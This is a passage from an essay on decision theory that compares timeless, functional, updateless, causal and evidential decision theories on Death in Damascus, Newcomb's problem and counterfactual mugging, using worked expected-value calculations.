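
### The procedure in words

A timeless agent considers each output his present computation could return, works out how good the world would be if the computation returned that output everywhere it runs, and returns the output with the best result. Andy therefore takes one box, because if his computation returned "one box", the copy would have taken one box too, and the million would be there.

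Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with an agent called Gloria, who faces only problems in which the result depends on what a person chooses, not on how she came to choose it. Gloria knows how each problem works, so she can list the result of being someone who makes each choice, and she makes the choice with the best result. Yudkowsky designed TDT to agree with Gloria on these problems and to handle others that she can't. Death in Damascus, as Gibbard and Harper describe it, is a problem Gloria can handle, because all that matters to Death is which city the traveller will be in. On her list, people who stay die in Damascus, and people who flee die in Aleppo after paying $1,000 for the journey.

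Timeless decision theory and EDT can give different answers when the correlation does not come from a copy or model of the agent's reasoning. In Yudkowsky's version of the smoking case, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% and 11% do. A simple application of EDT counts against chewing, as it does against smoking. A timeless agent chews, because the gene contains no copy or model of his reasoning. No arrow runs from his decision to the gene, so setting his decision to "chew" does not change his chance of having it. Yudkowsky allows that the gene might affect *which* decision computation a person runs. Even then, the same people would have had the gene if that computation had returned a different answer.

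### The missing algorithm and the later equation

The 2010 manuscript describes this procedure only in words. Yudkowsky writes that he is delaying the formal algorithm because he wants to add "some significant extra steps" related to Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, and that he would need to work through an example to show why they are necessary. The manuscript ends without the algorithm. This omission matters for Death in Damascus, where a causal agent has no ratifiable option, because it is unclear whether the finished theory would have tested the traveller's answer again after he reached it.

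The equation comes from functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares present as needing no ratification step. They write the causal rule and their own in the same form:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

*P* is the set of probabilities the agent starts with, *G* is his diagram, and *x* is what he has observed. *V* is the value of the outcome, and E is its expected value. "Argmaxₐ" means "the act *a* that maximizes the following quantity". In the causal rule, ACT is the node for the agent's physical act, and "OBS = x" means that he conditions on his observations.

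In the second rule, FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides. On the left it is the function the agent is computing, and on the right it is the node in his diagram that stands for the function's output. The rule isn't circular, because he doesn't need to know the output before he starts. He sets the node to each act in turn, compares the results, and returns the act with the best result.

Both rules use "do", but they apply it to different nodes. Suppose the traveller considers fleeing from a Death who always predicts correctly:

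| Theory | Node he sets to "flee" | City in Death's book | City he goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | His physical act | Either, with the same probabilities as before | Aleppo |
| FDT | The output of his decision function | Aleppo | Aleppo |

Yudkowsky and Soares describe this using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "the" is one *type*, and each printed instance of it is a *token*. A causal agent imagines a change in one token, the act he is about to perform, while a functional agent imagines a change in the type, and so in every instance of the same decision.

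The rules also treat observations differently. The functional agent uses his observation *x* as an input to his decision function instead of conditioning on it, so a different observation would give him a different node to set. This difference matters most when agents choose among policies, which assign an act to every possible observation.

### What the arrows mean

Some arrows in an FDT diagram don't represent physical causes, since the traveller's decision today doesn't physically cause what Death wrote yesterday. Yudkowsky and Soares call the broader relation *subjunctive dependence*. Two systems have it when they behave alike because both compute, or accurately model, the same function. Two calculators on opposite sides of the universe would have it even if humans had built one and aliens the other.

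In timeless decision theory, ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written something else if the display had been different. A coincidental match does not create subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would not have been green if the one in Paris had been.

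A function that returns "stay" for a given input does so as a matter of logic, so "if this function had returned 'flee'" describes something logically impossible. Philosophers call such a conditional a *counterpossible*. There is no generally accepted method for working out what would follow from one, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether the traveller could avoid the problem by asking what would happen if he used a *different* decision function, which involves no impossibility, and then copying the one that does best. But Death predicted the output of the function the traveller actually has. To make Death's prediction match the imagined choice, the traveller would have to suppose that Death predicted as if his actual function had behaved differently, which is the supposition he was trying to avoid. They point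 out that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible, and that people often think about how others would have predicted their behaviour. These examples give some reason to expect that a method exists, but they don't show what it is.

### Predictors that make mistakes

A predictor can work out an agent's decision without running an exact copy of the agent. Yudkowsky recalls the story of the schoolboy Gauss, whose teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw that the answer was 5,050 without doing the additions. A predictor might likewise find a shortcut to Andy's decision. If the shortcut provably gives the same answer as Andy's own reasoning, a single node can represent both.

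A predictor that is only usually right needs a separate node. Yudkowsky draws an arrow to it from the node for the agent's decision and attaches a probability. If Death's predictions are right 99% of the time whichever city the traveller chooses, setting the decision to "flee" puts Death in Aleppo with probability 0.99 and in Damascus with probability 0.01. Setting it to "stay" reverses those figures. The traveller now has a 1% chance of living in either city.

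The arrow runs from the decision to the prediction because changing Andy's computation would change the prediction, but tampering with the prediction would not change his choice.

Yudkowsky also describes how a predictor could be this accurate. It could simulate Andy a million times in rooms with walls of various colours, but never the green of the real room. If 999 in every 1,000 simulated Andys take only one box, the real one very probably will too, because he doesn't base such decisions on wall colour. The prediction would be much less reliable if Andy were so undecided that a slight disturbance could tip him either way.

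He calls the reasoning behind the arrow "somewhat ad-hoc" and thinks that causal diagrams are poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics. Knowing the first event in a chain of causes usually leaves some doubt about the last, whereas the first statement in a chain of proofs already settles the last, even if nobody has noticed. He wants the theory to give nearly the same advice for a nearly perfect predictor as for a perfect one, and the arrow achieves that in the cases he discusses. He would want to replace the arrow if it ever led an agent to give a high probability to something she could see was improbable.

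### Impossible worlds

Yudkowsky's main argument against the causal way of imagining a choice concerns Bob, a causal decision theorist who has seen the predictor make no mistakes in a thousand games of Newcomb's problem. When the next player takes only the opaque box, Bob correctly infers that it contains the million. On his own turn, he reasons that the predictor will have expected a causal decision theorist to take both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and would be empty even if he took only that one.

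Yudkowsky objects that Bob has dropped the diagram that worked for a thousand other players just because the player is now himself. He also objects to the world Bob imagines, where Bob takes one box although an exact simulation of him took two. The same computation would then have given two different answers, as if 678 × 987 were 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune. On this argument, the causal traveller makes the same mistake when he imagines himself safe in Aleppo while a Death who has correctly computed his decision waits in Damascus.

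Reasoning about impossible things can be reasonable. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a mathematician could sensibly ask what would follow if it were false. Once she has the proof, she can derive a contradiction from that supposition, and therefore anything else. Yudkowsky thinks Bob is like the mathematician who has the proof, because he can see that his supposition is contradictory while he is imagining it.

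Yudkowsky admits that TDT doesn't avoid impossible worlds either. A fixed computation can return only one output, so all but one of the alternatives that a timeless agent considers are logically impossible. He claims a narrower advantage for TDT, which is that its agents imagine "impossible worlds they do not know to be impossible", whereas Bob can already see that the world he imagines is inconsistent. Even a timeless agent who can guess her decision doesn't know it as a matter of logic, so long as she allows some chance that further thought will change it.

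A causal decision theorist can deny that he is imagining a contradiction, and Yudkowsky himself sketches how. Suppose the player and the simulation reach the same decision, but some force unknown to the predictor then presses the button for one box. There is nothing inconsistent about this, just as there is nothing inconsistent about a cosmic ray flipping a digit on one of the calculators. In the same way, the traveller can imagine that Death correctly predicts his decision to stay, but something then carries him off to Aleppo.

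This reply seems to me too much to ask of the word "choose".

A traveller deciding where to go wants to know what would happen if he *decided* on Aleppo, not if something overrode his decision. The reply does answer the charge of inconsistency, though, so that charge alone can't settle the dispute. The remaining disagreement is about which of the two suppositions should guide a choice.

Yudkowsky gives another reason to prefer the timeless method of prediction. Nobody can observe the results of a choice that nobody made, but an agent can test her predictions by trying a different choice. If a timeless agent takes both boxes once out of curiosity, she gets the $1,000 she predicted. If Bob takes only the opaque box once, he finds a million dollars where he had predicted nothing, and he has to say that his usual prediction didn't apply to that round.

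A causal agent can even be wrong about the result of the act he does perform, if he hasn't foreseen that he will perform it. Suppose the predictor has filled the opaque box in 63 of 100 games, and a third button takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full. An agent who assumes a 63% chance that the box is full values the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But the predictor leaves the box empty for people who take both, so he loses his $100. He can avoid this loss if he knows what he will do before he does it. In Death in Damascus that remedy isn't available, because knowing what he will do gives him a reason to do something else.

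### From TDT to FDT

Yudkowsky was writing about TDT on the forum LessWrong by 2009, and the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published his manuscript in 2010. According to the LessWrong wiki page *Timeless Decision Theory*, Wei Dai developed UDT in response to some of Yudkowsky's writing on the subject. A TDT agent updates on her observations before she compares her options, so she ignores any benefit that her way of choosing would have brought if events had gone differently. UDT takes those benefits into account.

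FDT began as an attempt to state what TDT and UDT have in common. Dai was invited to co-author the paper, in the hope that he would endorse it as true to the spirit of UDT. As the paper developed, however, it came to describe FDT as a change from physical to logical causation, with the output of the decision procedure as one more cause in the diagram. Dai had meant UDT to be closer to EDT, and he declined the invitation.

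LessWrong now describes TDT as replaced by FDT. It also calls FDT neutral on whether an agent should update on her observations before deciding, although the equation above is closer to Dai's approach because it doesn't condition on them. Yudkowsky and Soares list the 2010 manuscript and Dai's 2009 work among earlier explorations of similar ideas, along with work by philosophers such as Wolfgang Spohn and David Gauthier.

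The 2010 manuscript never discusses Death in Damascus, even though it quotes the paper in which Gibbard and Harper introduced the problem. Its closest example is a puzzle by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor may fill the opaque box either before or after the player chooses. A second, perfectly reliable predictor tells her that either she will take both boxes and the first predictor will act afterwards, or she will take one box and the first predictor has already acted. If she expects to take both, her choice will affect what goes into the box, so she has a causal reason to take one. If she expects to take one, the box is already full or empty, so she has a causal reason to take both. This is decision instability, but Yudkowsky uses the case only to show the causal agent's difficulty and doesn't draw a timeless diagram of it. Two later papers,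 Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) and Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, apply FDT to Death in Damascus.

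## Why does the timeless answer not change once it is foreseen?

To apply the timeless procedure, the traveller sets the node for his decision to each option in turn and follows the arrows. Suppose Death always predicts correctly. If the node is set to "stay", Death's book names Damascus, and the traveller dies there with $0. If it is set to "flee", the book names Aleppo, and he dies there with −$1,000 after paying for the journey. He therefore stays. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdict for Fiona, their functional agent. The million is "a lost cause", and she can save only the $1,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the same answer with smaller sums of $1,000 for a life and $1 for the trip.

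Now suppose that Death is right 99% of the time, whichever city the traveller chooses. Staying is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Fleeing gives him the same 1% chance of living and costs $1,000, so it is worth $9,000. If Death's accuracy is *r* for both cities, the two values are

V(stay) = (1 − r) × 1,000,000

V(flee) = (1 − r) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

The difference is $1,000 whatever *r* is. Even if Death guessed at random, the traveller would stay, because the journey would not improve his chances.

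### Why his expectations drop out

Neither value depends on what the traveller expects to do. To see why, let *q* again be his credence that he will stay, and let Death be 99% accurate. His credence that Death is in Damascus is then

p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)

A causal traveller treats Death's location as unaffected by his choice. The probability *p* that he assigns to that location depends on *q*, so his expectations about what he will do affect the result through his beliefs about where Death is.

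A timeless traveller sets a node that Death's location depends on, so the value of *p* depends on how he sets it. It is 0.99 if he sets the node to "stay" and 0.01 if he sets it to "flee". Both values come from Death's predictive accuracy, and neither depends on *q*.

| Credence that he will stay | CDT: staying | CDT: fleeing | TDT: staying | TDT: fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 | $989,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
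| 50% | $500,000 | $499,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| 0% | $990,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |

When the traveller foresees his own choice, only *q* changes. This changes the causal values and reverses their order, but the timeless values stay the same, and so does their order. The argument also works for ten cities, provided the value of going to each depends only on its payoffs and on how reliably Death foresees people going there.

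The table also shows that the two theories agree on two values. A causal traveller who is sure he will stay also values staying at $10,000, and one who is sure he will flee also values fleeing at $9,000. The timeless traveller compares those two figures with each other, whereas the causal traveller compares the value of the act he expects to perform with the value of the opposite act, which is always far higher.

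Staying is also ratifiable if the traveller uses timeless values, because even supposing he has decided to stay, staying is still worth $1,000 more than fleeing. Yudkowsky planned to add ratifiability steps to TDT but never published them. A test that used timeless values would not change the answer, but one that held Death's location fixed would bring the instability back.

The timeless traveller can also know what he is going to do. As Levinstein and Soares point out, a causal traveller can't rationally be certain of his choice before he makes it. If he were certain that he would go to Aleppo, he would either stay in Damascus and be wrong about his choice, or go and violate causal decision theory. A timeless traveller can work out that he will stay in Damascus, and still stay once he is certain of it.

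### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that Death's prediction depends on the traveller's decision. Levinstein and Soares illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed functional agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction would have been the same whatever her decision function returned. If Death based his prediction only on a trait like eye colour, a timeless traveller would have to treat Death's location as fixed, as a causal one does.

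The argument also assumes that the traveller's estimate of Death's accuracy doesn't change as he makes up his mind. It might change if Death foresees firm decisions better than shaky ones. The values of staying and fleeing would then both fall as he became more resolute, and staying would remain worth $1,000 more than fleeing only if Death's accuracy rose equally for both cities.

The most important condition is that the traveller has seen nothing that depends on his choice. Suppose he has glimpsed the page in Death's book and it reads "Damascus". When he imagines fleeing, he could suppose that the page would have read "Aleppo", but that contradicts what he has seen. Or he could keep the page as it is and suppose Death was wrong, in which case fleeing is worth $999,000. The calculation above can't settle which he should suppose, because it applies only when his decision is his only guide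 to where Death will be.

A vaguer clue causes a different problem. Suppose the traveller hears a rumour that Death has been asking the way to Aleppo. How likely he finds the rumour should depend partly on where he already expected to go. If he uses the rumour to set a probability for Death's location, and holds that probability fixed while he compares the cities, the comparison again depends on his expectations. He can then start switching between the cities like a causal traveller.

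The traveller has observed Death's warning, and the calculation above assumes that Death would have given this warning no matter which city the traveller was going to choose.

### When the traveller should flee

A timeless traveller doesn't always stay. Suppose Death foresees 99% of decisions to stay but only 95% of decisions to flee, perhaps because people who flee often do so on impulse. Staying is still worth $10,000, but fleeing is now worth 0.05 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $49,000, so the traveller should flee. This answer is as stable as the earlier answer to stay, because becoming certain that he will flee changes neither figure.

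Fleeing is better when Death's accuracy is more than 0.1 percentage points lower for people who flee than for people who stay, because a 0.1-point higher chance of living is worth the $1,000 that the journey costs. If Death correctly predicts 99% of those who stay and 98.9% of those who flee, the two choices are equally good. If he correctly predicts only 98.8% of those who flee, fleeing is better by $1,000.

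So foreseeing the timeless answer can't change it, but a small shift in the traveller's beliefs about Death can. This sensitivity disappears once Death is right about at least 99.9% of those who flee, because staying then can't be worse than fleeing, however well or badly Death predicts those who stay.

Unequal accuracy also makes the choice of theory matter more. When Death is equally accurate about both cities, a causal traveller who picks one arbitrarily loses at most the cost of the journey compared with a timeless traveller. With accuracies of 99% and 95%, the causal traveller is indifferent between staying and fleeing when his credence that he will stay is about 0.48. If he then stays with that probability, and Death foresees this pick as well as any other, he gets about $30,000 on average. The timeless traveller flees every time and gets $49,000 on average.

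### The traveller who is sure where Death is

A timeless traveller facing a perfect predictor ends his deliberation sure that he will stay in Damascus, and therefore sure that Death is there. He also knows that anyone in Aleppo is safe if Death is in Damascus, so it may seem that he should now go to Aleppo.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the same objection about Newcomb's problem. Fiona is almost certain that she will take only the opaque box, so she is about 99% sure that it contains the million. The objection is that she should then take the other $1,000 as well. But to consider taking both boxes, she has to imagine her decision function returning "both boxes" when given the beliefs and goals she has now. The predictor is good at working out what that function returns, so the opaque box is probably empty in the world she imagines. That world looks worse to her, so she takes only the opaque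 box.

They compare this with supposing that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. A mathematician who supposed so would expect other mathematical facts to be different too, such as the properties of elliptic curves, the equations central to the theorem's proof.

The traveller can reason in the same way. He believes Death is in Damascus because he expects to stay there. When he supposes that he decides to flee, he gives up that expectation, so he no longer has a reason to think Death is in Damascus. In the situation he imagines, Death is in Aleppo and he is $1,000 poorer.

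This reply shows that a traveller who keeps reasoning timelessly never finds a reason to change his mind, but it gives a causal decision theorist no reason to reason that way. She regards the entry in the book as a fact about the past, so learning what it says gives her the best possible reason to leave.

The traveller's way of imagining his options also explains why he refuses the survival ticket, which costs $1 and pays $11 if he lives. If Death is perfect, the ticket lowers the value of staying from $0 to −$1 and the value of fleeing from −$1,000 to −$1,001. If Death is 99% accurate, the ticket returns an average of 11 cents per dollar spent. The traveller would buy it only if Death were right less than 10 times in 11, or about 91% of the time, when it would be a good bet. He also estimates the same chance of survival when he chooses a city as he did an hour earlier, so nobody can profit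 from a change in his estimate.

### Evidential decision theory also stays

An evidential traveller also stays and refuses the ticket, but he doesn't need a node for his decision function to reach that answer. He asks how likely Death is to be in each city, given that he goes there himself. If Death predicts perfectly, the traveller is certain to die either way. As Arbital puts it, he counts himself as "doomed" in both cities and chooses the more comfortable way to spend his last days.

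His answer is stable as well, for a reason that is easy to see in the arithmetic. If Death is 99% accurate and the traveller's credence that he will stay is *q*, then

P(Death in Damascus | stay) = 0.99q ÷ q = 0.99

The credence *q* appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out, as does 1 − *q* when he considers fleeing. He therefore values staying at $10,000 and fleeing at $9,000, however sure he is that he will stay or flee. The timeless traveller assigns the same values. He also flees, like the timeless traveller, if Death foresees only 95% of decisions to flee.

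The cancellation fails when *q* is zero, because the calculation then divides zero by zero. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, restate EDT using category theory, a branch of mathematics, and find the same limit. In their version, updating on an observation has a uniquely defined result only if the observation had a positive probability. Yudkowsky and Soares handle such cases by having the evidential agent ignore any act with a probability of zero. But they note, crediting the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, that sufficiently extreme starting beliefs can then make the agent do anything.

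For example, a traveller who starts out certain that he will flee never considers staying. As he predicted, he pays $1,000 to ride to Aleppo, and he dies there. His choice is stable but worse than staying. A timeless traveller with the same starting belief would still compare both cities, because setting a node doesn't involve dividing by its probability.

One could reply that nobody is completely certain what he will do, because he might slip. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an act which happens only by accident is evidence of the accident. If Death foresaw decisions but not slips, an evidential traveller who was nearly certain to stay would take fleeing as a sign that Death had been wrong about him, so fleeing would look very attractive. EDT's stability therefore depends on Death predicting an act equally reliably however unlikely the traveller thinks it is.

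Evidential decision theorists who adopt Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement lose the stable answer, as causal decision theorists do. Given that the traveller has decided to stay, Death is probably in Damascus, so actually staying looks worse than leaving. If he has decided to flee, staying looks better.

Levinstein and Soares accept that plain EDT is right about unstable problems like this one, but say it is right "for the wrong reason", because it would give the same weight to a correlation that had nothing to do with the agent's reasoning. The basic Damascus case can't support that objection. Death's location is correlated with the traveller's choice because Death worked out what he would choose, and EDT and TDT both take such correlations into account. Someone who gives up CDT because of the wavering or the ticket could therefore adopt either EDT or TDT. To choose between them, she would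 need a case like the gene for throat abscesses, where the correlation has some other source.

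## How does updateless decision theory treat Death's warning?

The calculations so far have assumed that Death would warn the traveller he was coming no matter which city the traveller was going to choose. But Death might warn only some people, choosing them by predicting what they would do if warned. How the traveller would respond to a warning would then affect whether he gets one. Updateless decision theory takes this effect into account because its agents compare plans for responding to whatever they might observe, using the probabilities they had before they observed anything.

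### Dai's proposal

The theory comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong. Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon, so he combined ideas from the forum's discussions with some of his own. The name "updateless decision theory" came later.

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, S, and a string of data, X, containing all its memories and perceptions. It chooses an output, Y, by working out what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of something else. Every program that runs S on X, or runs different code that always gives the same outputs as S, would receive Y. Dai treats the physical world as a large program that runs S somewhere inside it. In Death in Damascus, S runs in the traveller's head, and Death runs S or something equivalent to make his prediction.

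The algorithm may not know which program describes its world, so it works with a list of candidates. Let E be a complete account of how all of them run, P_Y(E) the probability of that account if S returns Y on input X, and U(E) its value to the agent. The agent then returns

Y* = argmax_Y Σ_E P_Y(E) × U(E)

Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies the probabilities but does not specify how it would work, so his theory shares FDT's unsolved problem with counterpossibles.

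The data X determine which of S's outputs Dai's agent is choosing, but the agent keeps every world in the sum at its original weight. An agent who updated would set the probability of every world that conflicts with X to zero and scale up the rest. Dai's agent can skip a world only if nothing there depends on what S returns for X, because such a world adds the same amount to the value of every output.

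This doesn't stop the agent from learning. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent sees the colours drawn so far and states a probability that the next ball will be red. It scores well if its probabilities are accurate. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. A Bayesian would give the same numbers, but Dai's agent reaches them by finding the policy that scores best on average over every order in which the balls could come out.

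### From single outputs to policies

In Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, the agent chooses an output for the input it has received. Dai later noticed that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which somebody tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The person also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

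Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent is confident that it would have asked for $10 on tails. If it treats that other choice as independent of this one, it expects to get nothing by asking for $20, so it asks for $10. The same reasoning leads it to ask for $10 on tails. Its two choices agree, but it could have had $20 by asking for $20 in both cases.

UDT 1.1 removes the problem by choosing a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. If π stands for a policy, the agent first finds

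π* = argmax_π Σ_E P_π(E) × U(E)

and then does whatever π* assigns to the observation it has actually made. In the coin example, "take $20 whatever the coin shows" is the best of the four policies, so the agent always gets $20. One can picture a policy as a giant lookup table, an image from a comment below Dai's 2009 post. The agent works out what the best table would contain and reads off one entry.

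Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies. They write their equation in terms of single acts because the difference doesn't affect any of the problems in their paper.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) is the standard case for separating updateless theories from those that update first. Omega, an honest being that predicts people's choices perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. You first hear about the arrangement when Omega tells you the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

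Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. The updateless agent uses these figures even after hearing that the coin landed tails, so she pays.

A timeless agent updates first, so she considers only what the LessWrong article on Yudkowsky's theory calls the "current branch". In that branch the coin has landed tails and nobody will receive $10,000. Paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing, so she refuses.

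People's intuitions also depend on how the problem is described. LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* reports Yudkowsky's view that most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of their world and often made such offers.

LessWrong presents UDT as a solution to *dynamic inconsistency*, in which an agent would commit in advance to a choice that she won't want to make when the time comes. Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay Omega, although both would have promised to pay if asked early enough. A causal agent would promise only if asked before Omega examines her to make its prediction, since her promise can't influence the prediction after that.

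If a traveller who follows causal decision theory could bind himself before Death made the prediction, he would promise to stay in Damascus, because the promise would cause Death to write "Damascus" and would save him the $1,000 journey. But once Death has written the entry, he sees no reason to keep to that plan. An updateless agent acts as though she had already made every commitment she would have wanted to make, including those she never had a chance to consider.

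Whether an updateless agent pays Omega depends on the probabilities she starts with. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If she will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Even after she meets Omega, she counts what her policy would have earned from No-mega.

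The agent's policy doesn't affect how the coin lands in Nesov's example, but in other problems it affects what the agent observes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can start a program that will publish a victim's secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would hurt the blackmailer too, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim would pay. Causal and evidential agents pay when they receive the blackmail letter, which makes them good targets. Fiona, the functional agent, would refuse, so a perfect predictor never sends her the letter.

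If the blackmailer sometimes wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay, Fiona will occasionally receive a letter and suffer the full loss. She still refuses if this happens to refusers less than 0.1% of the time, because refusing then costs her less than $1,000 on average.

### When Death speaks to everyone

Suppose first that Death is coming for the traveller and will tell him so whatever his policy is. The warning is then equally likely under every policy, so the only entry in the lookup table that matters is the city he goes to when he hears it. If Death is right 99% of the time about both cities, a policy of staying is worth $10,000 and a policy of fleeing is worth $9,000, the same as for a timeless traveller.

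The traveller might give some weight to worlds in which Death never comes for him. These worlds add the same amount to both policies, so they don't affect the comparison. If he originally thought there was a 2% chance that Death would come, staying would be better by 2% of $1,000, or $20. His answer is stable for the same reason as the answer from timeless decision theory.

The remaining difference between the theories is in how an agent imagines a different output. A timeless agent sets a node, whereas Dai preferred to stay closer to EDT. Nate Soares, quoted on LessWrong, recalls that Dai was hoping for a method based on "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution". On that approach, an agent treats "my algorithm returns 'flee'" as a statement she is unsure of and asks how likely each outcome is if it is true. Like an evidential agent, she would presumably have to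 give every output some probability. The difference doesn't matter in Death in Damascus, because both methods lead from "flee" to a prediction of "Aleppo".

### How Death decides whom to warn

In Arbital's treatment of the problem, an updateless agent first asks how Death decides whom to warn. In the folk tale, Death truthfully tells a man that he will die tomorrow, but Death can't truthfully warn everyone who is about to die. Suppose roof tiles will fall on a traveller tomorrow if he is in Damascus, and he would flee to safety in Aleppo if Death warned him. A warning would be false because he would leave and live, but without one he would stay and die.

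Some rule must therefore cover people whom Death can't truthfully warn. Arbital considers two. Under both, Death checks each day whether warning a person would lead to that person's death the next day, and speaks if it would. Under Rule K, Death otherwise says nothing, and the person may still die. Under Rule L, Death otherwise says nothing and spares the person. (One can remember the letters as "kills anyway" and "lets live".)

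Suppose, for illustration, that a fatal accident awaits the traveller in Damascus with a probability of 1%, and that another independently awaits him in Aleppo with the same probability. He stays in Damascus if Death says nothing, and Death follows Rule K.

| Where an accident awaits | Probability | If he stays when warned | If he flees when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither city | 98.01% | No warning, lives | No warning, lives |
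| Damascus only | 0.99% | Warning, dies in Damascus | No warning, dies in Damascus |
| Aleppo only | 0.99% | No warning, lives | Warning, dies in Aleppo |
| Both cities | 0.01% | Warning, dies in Damascus | Warning, dies in Aleppo |

He has a 1% chance of dying if his policy is to stay when warned, and a 1.99% chance if his policy is to flee. Fleeing exposes him to accidents in Aleppo without protecting him from those in Damascus, because Death doesn't warn him when Damascus is the only dangerous city.

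The updateless traveller stays when Death warns him. If survival is worth $1,000,000 and the journey costs $1,000, the policy of staying when warned has an expected value of $990,000. The policy of fleeing when warned has an expected value of 0.9801 × $1,000,000 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $980,090, since he makes the journey only on the 1% of occasions when Death speaks. Staying is better by $9,910, almost all of which comes from the lower risk of death.

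Making Aleppo safer wouldn't change this. If the risk is *d* in Damascus and *a* in Aleppo, the traveller who flees when warned dies with probability a + (1 − a)d, which is never less than *d*.

The illustration assumes that he stays when Death is silent. If he can also choose where to go in that case, he has four policies. The two that send him to the same city with or without a warning carry a 1% risk, and the two that make him change cities in response to a warning carry a 1.99% risk. Suppose a traveller who uses UDT 1.0 is convinced that he would go to Aleppo if Death said nothing. He should then go to Aleppo when warned too, because staying in Damascus would nearly double his risk. Likewise, if he is convinced that he would go to Aleppo when warned, he should go there when Death is silent. He could therefore end up paying for the journey every time. Under the revised theory, UDT 1.1,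 he compares all four policies and always stays.

Under Rule L, it makes sense to go somewhere safer. Arbital suggests waiting near the emergency room of a well-run hospital. Suppose the risk of a fatal accident there is 0.5% and getting there costs $1,000. Death spares the traveller whenever a warning would not come true, so a traveller who goes to the hospital when warned dies only if he would have a fatal accident there. His risk is 0.5%, compared with 1% if he stays at home. When he hears the warning, he still expects to die at the hospital. His policy helps him on days when he would have died at home but not at the hospital, because Death cannot truthfully warn him and so lets him live.

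Under Rule K, the same policy would raise his risk to 1.495%, so he can't choose a policy without assigning a probability to each rule. With these numbers, he should plan to go to the hospital if he thinks Rule K is less than about 50% likely, and to stay at home otherwise. According to Arbital, he can guess this probability if he has no good information.

### When the warning makes Aleppo attractive

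In this case, an agent who updates on the warning can reach the same answer as the updateless traveller by simpler reasoning. If Death's warnings always come true, the traveller will die in either city, so he might as well save the $1,000.

To separate the two lines of reasoning, suppose the traveller's children live in Aleppo. A last night there is worth $1,000 more to him than one in Damascus, even after accounting for the trouble of the trip. His work still keeps him in Damascus whenever Death says nothing, and Death still follows Rule K, with a 1% risk in each city.

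An agent who takes the warning as settled goes to Aleppo. He is going to die tomorrow wherever he is, and he would rather spend the evening with his children. The updateless traveller stays in Damascus. A policy of going when warned is worth 0.9801 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $980,110, and a policy of staying when warned is worth $990,000. (If nothing kept him in Damascus and every night in Aleppo were worth the extra $1,000, his best policy would be to go there every day, warned or not.)

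By the time the updateless traveller hears the warning, he can no longer benefit from the lower risk. He gives up his last evening with his children to follow a policy that would have protected him if the accidents had turned out differently, much as the agent in Nesov's example gives up $100. A critic will ask why he should still care about what would have happened in that case.

It is harder to say what a timeless traveller would do, because "update on the warning first" can mean two things. He could first revise his beliefs about the accidents, then hold them fixed while he compares the cities. If he expects to stay, a true warning means that an accident awaits in Damascus, while the risk in Aleppo is still 1%. His decision doesn't cause the accidents, so he uses the same probabilities whichever city he considers, and going to Aleppo looks worth $991,000. But once he expects to go, the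 warning means that the accident is in Aleppo. Staying then looks worth $990,000, so he wavers as a causal traveller does.

Alternatively, he could imagine each choice and then look only at the worlds in which Death warns him. He dies in all of these worlds whether he stays or goes, but if he goes, he sees his children first.

| How he treats the warning | Value of staying when warned | Value of going when warned |
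|---|---|---|
| Fixes his beliefs about the accidents, expecting to stay | $0 | $991,000 |
| Fixes his beliefs about the accidents, expecting to go | $990,000 | $1,000 |
| Imagines each choice, then counts only worlds with a warning | $0 | $1,000 |
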